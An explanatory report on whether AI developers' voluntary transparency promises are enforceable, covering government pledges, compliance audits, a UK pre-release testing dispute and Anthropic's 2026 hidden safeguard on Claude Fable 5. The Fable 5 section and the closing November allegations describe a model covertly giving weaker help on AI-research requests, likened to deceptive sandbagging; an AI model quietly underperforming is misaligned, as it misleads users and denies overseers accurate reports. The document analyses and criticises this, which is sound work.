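# Whether Public Commitments to Transparency Create Enforceable Accountability for AI Developers

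## What have AI developers promised, and what makes a promise enforceable?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have publicly promised to publish the results of safety tests, report dangerous capabilities, explain how they will handle severe risks, and deal honestly with the people who use their products. No law required most of these promises. Governments, especially the United States, accepted them in place of binding rules or while working out what such rules should contain.

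A transparency commitment is a developer's public promise to disclose information about its models, tests, incidents or policies, or to be honest with users. It is voluntary if no law required the developer to make it. Accountability goes further, requiring the developer to explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences if the explanation is inadequate. Whether public promises of openness produce accountability has become a more pressing practical question since 1 January 2026, when SB 53, a California law, began requiring large developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

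### Five kinds of promise

The most formal promises are pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House under President Biden. Eight more firms signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the companies took on:

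- testing models by "red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find its faults
- sharing information about risks with governments and with each other
- protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- helping people recognise AI-generated content
- reporting publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety tests
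- researching risks to society
- working on "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and cancer

Some of the wording is very loose. On risks to society, for example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break that promise. The July text was also narrow. It covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a weaker model without the pledge applying. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to the company's own most advanced model. The signatories said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' commitments, which still have whatever force they had originally.

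In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would treat the risk from a model as intolerable. They also promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their risk commitments, with two exceptions that each company judges for itself: where disclosure "would increase risk" and where it would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

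President Trump signed the newest pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk), the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and OpenAI (its president, Greg Brockman). Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence".

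Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies commit to four layers of controls and audits. They will monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes any problems they find. The signatories say it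 "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" either way.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause about hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Mascellino also notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the firms to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei stressed to journalists that the accord was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

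The accord improves on the 2023 promises by adding an outside auditor who looks at the whole system of controls, but it is less open than they were. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. The text that webindia123 reproduced also sets no deadline and names no body outside the companies to confirm that the auditors and committees exist.

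Safety frameworks are a different kind of promise, which a developer makes in its own name about its own future conduct. OpenAI's first, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, required the company to score each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. It set an unconditional rule that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", where "post-mitigation" means after the company has added its safeguards. Few promises in this field are as exact, but OpenAI wrote the scale, did the scoring and kept the right to revise both. In April 2025, it replaced that scale with another.

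A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, describes past work more than future plans. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced the card for its model GPT-4o as "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House", and the card fulfilled the 2023 pledge of public reporting. It also contained factual claims about tests and results, which, unlike statements of good intentions, can be true or false.

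The terms of use and privacy policies that users accept when they open an account also contain some of the plainest promises of disclosure that developers make, though few people read them. In terms that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI promised users "at least 30 days" of notice before changes that "materially adversely impact" them.

The loosest promises are statements of identity, in which a company tells the public what sort of company it is. Anthropic has built much of its name on honesty. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character it wants its model Claude to have, the company wrote that Claude should "basically never lie". That sentence is about the model, and how far it also commits the people who run the model is open to argument. OpenAI put its promise in its name. When it launched in December 2015, it announced that its researchers would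 be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". Outsiders could take this as a promise of open research, but within weeks co-founder Ilya Sutskever told colleagues in an email, which OpenAI released in 2024, that the "open" meant sharing the benefits of AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

### Why transparency is not yet accountability

A developer can keep all of these promises without being accountable to anyone. Published information has an effect only if it reaches someone who can judge it and that person, or someone they can persuade, can impose consequences on the developer when the information is unsatisfactory.

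Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, work through the first half of that chain. Both spent decades on corporate reporting about climate and human rights, and they argue that companies should begin from the decision a reader has to make. Investors decide where to put money, so they need to know about risks to the business. Governments need to know the effects on society in order to write and enforce rules. Civil society groups need to know how a company affects people, and AI researchers need technical detail. A model's scores on benchmarks may be useful to a researcher or a customer and mean very little to an investor or a policymaker. The authors also ask for regular schedules and standard formats, so that readers can compare one company or one year with another. That matters for catching broken promises, since an omission is much easier to spot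 in a form that always has the same boxes. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose draft disclosure recommendations the article promotes, and Allison-Hope counts it as a client. The point about audiences does not depend on adopting their scheme.)

The people who can judge a developer's disclosures are often not the people who can act on them. A researcher who reads a system card may see that an important test is missing but can only complain publicly. A state attorney general, who can sue companies on the public's behalf, may not know which tests to expect.

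BBB National Programs, a US non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, made a related distinction between voluntary review and accountability in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). It was responding to an executive order under which developers may let the government examine powerful models shortly before release. The organisation wrote that such a review lets officials and companies exchange information, but that accountability usually also requires standards, independent evaluation and some way of checking conduct against "stated commitments". BBB National Programs has an interest in this argument because it sells independent oversight, but the distinction is sound, and the 2023 pledge illustrates it well.

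Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor whether the signatories kept their pledges or to tell the public. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything, so outsiders could not tell how well a company protected its model weights. The companies' average score was 53%, but the researchers could count only what each had disclosed. A low score might therefore mean that a company had broken a promise or that it had kept one without describing it. Companies sometimes have decent reasons for silence, since security details can help an attacker and a firm may lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government. The researchers worry that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action by a company that has changed nothing. In that case the promise does some harm, because it removes the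 pressure for something firmer.

They also acknowledge that voluntary measures have advantages. Companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, aim for more than minimal legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. BBB National Programs adds that courts and regulators often later use voluntary standards to decide what counts as reasonable conduct. A promise that has no legal force when a company makes it may therefore gain some later.

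### A four-part test

Four questions separate a promise that can hold a developer from one that cannot.

1. Is the promise specific? There has to be some conduct that would clearly break it.
2. Can anyone see a breach? The evidence must reach people outside the company, or at least someone inside who is free to speak.
3. Does anyone have the power to act? This could be a court, a regulator, a customer or an investor.
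4. Does the sanction cost more than keeping the promise?

The last question needs some arithmetic, because a developer that thinks only about money will discount a penalty by the odds of escaping it. Let *p* be the chance that someone notices a breach, *q* the chance that someone with power then acts, *S* the cost they impose, and *C* what the company saves by breaking its word. The promise holds such a company only if

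*p* × *q* × *S* > *C*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that finishing a safety report on time would delay a launch by a week and cost the company $20 million. If a regulator notices half of all breaches, always acts on them, and can fine the company $1 million, the expected penalty is only $500,000, so the company saves money by breaking its promise. If half of all breaches instead led to the loss of a $100 million contract, the expected loss would be $50 million, and the company would have a financial reason to publish on time. The expected penalty is the chance that a breach is noticed, multiplied by the chance that someone acts on it and by the size of the penalty. If any of these is zero, so is the expected penalty, which is why even a ruinous fine can't deter a breach that no one can detect. Vague wording prevents detection because no one can identify a breach if the promise doesn't make clear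 what would count as one.

Real companies are less calculating than this, and some keep promises because their staff believe in them. No one can measure *p* or *q* with much confidence, either. The inequality describes the incentives that remain when pressure from a deadline or a competitor outweighs the staff's belief in a promise.

No conduct would contradict the statement "we value transparency", so a company cannot be shown to have broken it. A company could publish nothing for a year and still maintain that it values transparency but values security more. Lawyers call this sort of language puffery, meaning praise too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim on which someone could rely. Critics can still quote the statement back at the company, which may embarrass it, but they would be criticizing its character rather than identifying a breach.

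"We will publish a risk tier for each new model" does much better, because anyone can check whether the tier is on the company's website. But the company has not said when it will publish, or whether an updated version of an old model counts as new. If it uses a model only internally, outsiders may never learn that there was a tier to publish. They also can't check whether a published tier is correct without the test results, which the company did not promise to release. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its exact goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it, and they suggest a public progress report after six months. A version closer to their advice might read: "On the day we release any model, including an update, we will publish its risk tier and the test results behind it."

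Better drafting settles only the first two questions. Whether anyone can act on a broken promise, and whether the consequences would hurt the company, depends on where the company makes the promise. In a blog post, the redrafted sentence may give nobody any rights. In a contract with a large customer, the same words could support a lawsuit. If a statute requires the company to keep its published policies, a regulator could seek a fine. A more precise promise also exposes the company to more legal risk, so a developer that expects enforcement has good reason to write vaguely.

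A promise can be enforced through reputation, contract or regulation. Users, employees, journalists and business partners can leave, protest or refuse to deal with a developer without needing a legal right. They can react even to a vague statement of identity, but nobody controls how severe the reaction is or which developer it affects. Contract gives the other party to an agreement a claim in court, so enforcement depends on the terms of use and business deals, and on whether the promise is part of them. Regulation relies on public authorities and statutory duties. These duties come from consumer law against deception, securities law on what companies tell investors, and newer laws written for AI. The older laws already apply to some AI companies. BBB National Programs points to cases that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought without an AI-specific statute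 against DoNotPay and Air AI over claims about AI that the firms could not support.

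## How well have developers kept their promises of openness?

Developers have kept their promises of openness unevenly, as far as outsiders can tell. They almost always describe what a new model can do, but far fewer publish what their safety tests found. Researchers have tried several times to measure compliance, but their figures reflect what developers disclose more reliably than how they behave.

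### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure this, covering the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. The White House had set no test for whether a company had kept its word, so the researchers divided the commitments into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question. They looked for answers in material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety policies, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

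Scoring the promise to empower trust and safety teams took a lot of interpretation because the White House never defined "empower". The researchers required a company to name such a team and to indicate in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection earned the point with documents about safety assessments before launch and their teams' power to block malicious users. The other fourteen companies scored zero. Anthropic was among them, even though it describes speeding up safety work as a key goal of the whole company, because the researchers found no evidence that it empowered a particular team. Inflection passed even though Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024. A much fairer test would be hard to derive from the White House's wording, but the results depend heavily on what each company happened to write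 down.

OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the published abstract, a point lower than in the longer version of the paper. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights: the abstract reports an average of 17%, with eleven companies on zero. (The paper's own table of scores has 23% and ten companies, because it credits Palantir with full marks. The result is poor either way.)

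Companies may have received some of the zeros because they withheld information that could help thieves. But for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

The scoring was generous elsewhere. Companies without audio or image models automatically passed all four questions on labelling AI-generated content. This gave Anthropic four of its 24 points and helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%, compared with 84% among the eight companies that do have such models. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting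 child sexual exploitation there.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. Part of that gap comes from the scoring method, because membership alone earned points on sharing information. But this could affect only two of the 30 questions, or about seven percentage points, so it doesn't explain most of the gap. The larger AI developers may do more, or they may have more people to write about what they do.

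Companies were more confident about their own compliance than the researchers were. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this as public reporting. Salesforce cited a reward scheme for people who report vulnerabilities but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. More usefully, Anthropic published a page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it says it has taken, which gives outsiders claims they can dispute.

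### Who answers when asked

Companies that stayed silent did not necessarily breach the White House commitments, but they had less excuse for silence under an accord on elections. In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, agreed in Munich to limit deceptive AI-generated content about elections. One of their eight commitments was to be open with the public about how they were doing it.

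A year later, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, compared what the signatories had reported on three occasions. About 85% gave some information to Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, after he wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website that autumn. When the Brennan Center asked for more in December, 12 of the 27 replied. Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

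That measures how much the companies talked about, since the reviewers accepted every claim without checking it. Some claims contained little to check. The platform X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation, but described no specific steps. The reviewers could not have gone much further, because the accord set no common measures of progress and gave no outsider the right to audit the companies.

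Some of the drop is probably because companies are more willing to answer a powerful senator than a think tank. But the Brennan Center also asked last, after the US election, and wanted information beyond what the companies had already supplied. Some companies may have been tired of the subject.

Developers' willingness to answer also makes the industry's best-known measure of openness harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition (the accompanying paper gives 40). The index measures openness whether or not a company has promised it, but a 17-point fall looks bad in a year when nearly every developer was still professing transparency.

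The fall is partly due to changes in the index. In 2025 the researchers rewrote some of the questions and made others harder. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did poorly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies averaged about 49.

Participation also fell. In 2025, only 30% of the companies the index team approached agreed to prepare a report on themselves, down from 74%. The 2024 reports had included, on average, previously unpublished information on about 17 of the index's 100 questions. For companies that declined in 2025, the team had to gather the evidence itself and could not find what they had never published. A company that stops preparing reports may therefore lose points even if it withdraws no documents.

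Even so, some of the decline is probably real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, although Meta did submit a report. Mistral and Anthropic did not submit reports. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, while Anthropic's fell by less than ten points. IBM's score rose to 95, the highest any company has had. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens once people start using their models.

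None of these audits can show that a high-scoring developer behaves safely. A company that described a weak test very well could earn the same point as one that ran a strong test. A company could also weaken its safety framework and then comply fully with the weaker version.

### Late and missing model reports in 2025

Individual cases are easier to judge than averages because readers can compare a model's launch date with the date of its report. Three developers released major models in 2025 without the safety documentation outsiders had come to expect, each for a different reason.

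Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most intelligent model, but did not publish a model card, its term for a system card. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Free users of Google's app had access to the model when she spoke. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

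OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and said that none was coming because it was "not a frontier model". xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, on 9 July. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a card until 20 August, six weeks after release.

Whether these companies broke a promise depends on how one reads some very loosely worded commitments. The 2023 White House pledge to report publicly set no deadline, so Google did not miss one by reporting three weeks late. OpenAI's explanation depends on the meaning of "current industry frontier" in the pledge, which gave GPT-4 as an example. If "current" meant July 2023, the pledge clearly covered GPT-4.1, which was stronger than GPT-4. If the frontier moves with each new release, OpenAI could fairly argue that it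 did not have to publish a report. xAI never signed the White House pledge. It did sign the Seoul commitments, but those do not require a report with every model.

Google's explanation is the weakest of the three. The word "experimental" may describe a company's plans for a model, but it makes little difference to the risk once anyone can use it. A report published weeks after release is still useful to researchers, but it comes too late to help customers decide whether to adopt the model at launch or to let critics object beforehand. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and critics have already alleged breaches.

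### The dispute over UK testing

In September 2026 the debate shifted from what developers publish to whom they allow to test their models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, often before their release, but it cannot compel developers to give it access. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards available only to approved partners, without first giving the institute access.

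The Financial Times first reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI safety testing institute before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's description of this as the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was a first for Anthropic. The British government avoided criticising the company. Its spokesperson said that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the previous week.

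Anthropic gave no direct explanation. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the closest thing to one, a passage in Anthropic's launch announcement. It said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

Politico gave a fuller reason on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered models the two companies had launched two days earlier, Claude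 Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The official also said that this had been US policy for "every new frontier model". That does not quite fit the case of GPT-6 Astra, unless US officials had finished their own tests before the British began. Anthropic never confirmed that it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, so the link is likely but unproven.

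The arrangement did not last long. On 12 October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had withdrawn its request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the same day that testing before release would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" of access to the latest models but would not promise that the outcome was permanent, because Britain was relying on someone else's technology.

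It is difficult to find a promise that Anthropic broke. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's work with the US and UK governments "voluntary" and describes an "ongoing partnership" in which government testers had access to its systems at various stages of development. A reader could easily expect that access to continue, but the company did not promise to share every model. The Seoul commitments do not settle whether it must, because they refer to evaluations by developers' "home governments" and other bodies those governments consider appropriate, which leaves an American company free to follow the US government's wishes.

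Anthropic also had good reason not to defy the White House. In June the US had imposed export restrictions that cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. Britain could not impose a comparable penalty. In the earlier inequality, *S* was close to zero for disappointing the UK institute and possibly very large for defying the US government. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth".

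The loss would have mattered for safety as well as British pride. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that the UK institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The public might also have learned less from tests in Washington. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, notes growing concern about the secrecy of the Trump administration's AI security framework.

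### Which promises companies keep

The scores that Wang and colleagues gave for individual questions are more revealing than the overall averages. These are some of the White House promises, with the number of companies that had published enough evidence to earn the point:

| Promise | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for developing shared safety practices | 16 |
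| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Report the model's limitations | 12 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Report the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The same commitment covers reporting capabilities and reporting safety evaluations, and a company could easily do both in one document. All sixteen companies reported capabilities, which also advertises their products, but only five showed that they had reported safety evaluations, which might put customers off. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on capabilities to market forces. Joining a forum was also easy, since every company earned that point by belonging to a consortium that the US government had set up.

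A developer's customers also seem to affect how open it is. Stanford CRFM found that developers selling mainly to other businesses were much more open than those selling to consumers or to both. On questions about the resources used to build a model, the four business suppliers scored about five times as many points on average as the other nine companies. A bank buying an AI system can refuse to sign until it learns where the training data came from, which an individual user cannot do. Commercial interest can also favour silence. Developers facing copyright lawsuits have an obvious reason to say little about their training data, one of the areas where they are most opaque according to the index.

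Commercial interest only partly explains which promises companies have kept. Half of the White House signatories scored zero on the commitment to reward people for reporting faults in their models, although companies that offer such rewards have every reason to advertise them to attract reports. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although this seems an easy way to gain good publicity. Companies in similar businesses have also moved in opposite directions. Of the six that Stanford CRFM has scored in all three editions of its index, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives.

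The newest review finds a similar split in what developers disclose after release. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI examined more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. It rated the leading companies' progress in disclosing how people use their models as "significant", but their progress in reporting incidents and policy violations as "moderate" and everyone else's as "limited". These ratings are broad judgements rather than scores, and several large developers are members of Partnership on AI. The public now knows a good deal about what people use AI for, but the reviewers found that it still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

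Developers report cases of child sexual abuse material, which US law already requires online services to report when they become aware of it. But the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

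## What happened when Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 became known?

In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for hiding a restriction on Claude Fable 5 from its users. It had described the restriction in a public document on the day it released the model, but many people who read the description still felt deceived.

### A limit that users could not see

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the general public, with extra safeguards against misuse. (Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners.) In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn" and described three, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Separate AI systems called classifiers would look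 for requests in these areas. When they found one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, would answer instead. Anthropic said users "will be informed whenever this occurs".

Anthropic described a fourth restriction only in the model's 319-page system card. It applied to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as work on the chips and computer systems used to train them. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would adjust the request or the model to make the help less effective. The company wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The programmer Simon Willison believed that Anthropic had never announced a hidden safeguard before, though OpenAI has also rerouted some coding requests.

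Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the figure from the original card, as does *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release. The current card omits it because Anthropic rewrote the passage two days after publishing it. Outsiders could not test the estimate because affected users would see nothing unusual.

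The average also doesn't show how uneven the risk was. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these organisations sent an average amount of traffic, then 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1) would have received deliberately weaker help. AI companies probably use Claude far more than the average customer does, which would lower the share. Still, a team building language models faced a much higher risk than 3 in 10,000, while almost all other customers faced none, and Anthropic gave customers no way to tell which group they were in.

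In the card, Anthropic gave two reasons for having a limit. It worried about speeding up AI development, particularly by rivals whose safeguards might be inadequate for their models. Its terms of service also banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the ban alone did little to stop customers who were willing to break it.

Neither reason explains why Anthropic kept the limits secret. Anthropic addressed that only after the backlash, in a statement that Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). People who want to get around a visible limit can send many versions of a request and see which ones trigger it. Making the limit robust to this probing takes time and means blocking more harmless requests. A hidden limit doesn't show users which requests trigger it, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly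 and release the model sooner, "with very few false positives" (harmless requests that the classifiers flag by mistake).

The reasoning is sound but incomplete, since it would also justify hiding the limits on biology and cybersecurity, where a successful attacker could do more obvious harm. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this objection without resolving it. The most likely explanation is a lack of time. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its other safeguards, and it stressed in the statement that it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. It seems to have hidden this limit so that it could meet a launch date with a safeguard that was not yet ready for people to probe.

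After the criticism began, a spokesperson gave Fortune another reason, saying the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The original passage in the card mentioned other AI developers but not foreign states.

### Disclosed or discovered?

The news came from Anthropic's own system card, though press accounts disagree about this. The original card described the limit and specified that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". A reader on the forum Hacker News quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone posted the *System Card* there. The list of changes in Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that an earlier version described the initial safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that researchers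 noticed Fable 5 quietly sending requests to a lesser model, and that Anthropic had not disclosed this in the documentation. It is wrong about both the switch and the lack of disclosure. Quiroz-Gutierrez correctly traces the news to the card but repeats the mistake about switching models.

Readers learned of the policy because Anthropic had disclosed it in its own text. They would have struggled to discover it by spotting weakened answers from the model.

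Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the information as "buried", which is a little unfair. The passage was in the introduction, around page 13. But few customers open a system card at all, and Anthropic had left the restriction out of the places where they were more likely to look. It was missing from the announcement. It was also missing from the card's executive summary, which names only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas. (Anthropic's list of changes records no edit to the summary on this point.)

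The omission from the announcement probably did the most damage. The announcement promised to cover each new safeguard, listed three, and assured users that they would be told, so readers would reasonably conclude that Fable 5 had no hidden limits. The hidden limits belonged on that list because Anthropic called them "new interventions" in the card, though it could reply that the announcement refers readers to the card for its "wider suite of safeguards".

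Allison-Hope and Wallace advise starting from the decision a reader has to make. Here, a researcher choosing a model for a training project needed to know about the limit before paying for the model, and then, while using it, whether the limit had weakened a particular answer. A careful reader of the card could learn that the limit existed, but nobody could tell whether it had affected a given answer.

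Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's character, made the policy harder to defend. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that the constitution asks Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (underperforming on purpose). Forethought considers it plausible that the hidden limit went against this commitment. Anthropic could answer that the constitution describes how it trains the model, whereas the company imposed the limit on the model in use. That distinction matters for deciding whether Anthropic broke a promise, but it would not help a user who had received the weakened answer.

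### The reaction and the reversal

By 10 June, researchers and developers were accusing Anthropic of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "shockingly hostile and a terrible look". Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research (quoted in The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5*).

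In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds language models, found the visible limits frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to set them. Lambert objected to the hidden limit because it misled users. Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research too, and suspected that the company was protecting its market position in the name of safety. Willison disliked having a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

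Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow the race towards more powerful AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic was doing the reverse. Its stated concern was about developers with weaker safeguards, and it presumably thinks its own are strong, which partly answers Howard's objection. But this leaves Anthropic to judge which developers are safe enough, and it has a commercial interest in what it decides.

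The secrecy also caused practical problems. When a visible safeguard blocks harmless work, users complain and the developer can correct it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that hiding a safeguard removes this feedback, so the safeguard could keep making mistakes or gradually cover more topics without anyone outside noticing. The essay describes conversations with several safety researchers who could not tell whether their own work would trigger the limit and were very reluctant to use Fable 5 as a result. Some of that research asks how to detect a model that deliberately underperforms while appearing to try its best, and Anthropic had now made a model do something that would look much the same to the user.

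On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but switched it that week to a visible fallback, with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged requests. People using Claude's apps would see which model had replied. Developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback. On 11 June the company revised the system card and listed the changes. The list shows that an earlier safeguard existed, but the original wording survives only in copies and quotations.

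Making the limits visible led to more wrongly flagged requests, but it is hard to say how many more. Anthropic's explanation implies an increase, since it had chosen a hidden limit partly to keep mistakes rare. In the revised card, Anthropic wrote that it had "prioritized robustness and coverage" to launch sooner, and promised to make the classifiers more precise later. It deleted the 0.03% estimate without replacing it. One commenter on the essay had already lost access to Fable 5 partway through checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter admitted that they would not have known without the notice, because the quality of the work was still high.

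Lambert credited Anthropic with moving quickly but said the change did "not fully address the trust that has been broken". Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### The sabotage allegations of November 2026

Five months later, many developers were ready to believe that Anthropic was secretly limiting Claude again. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, the chief executive of MagicPath, who had worked for Anthropic, posted that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" if people used them for research. The post had nearly 3 million views when MadRobot published *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026). Schirano had also built DoNotSabotage, a tool that sends such work to a model from OpenAI or Google instead.

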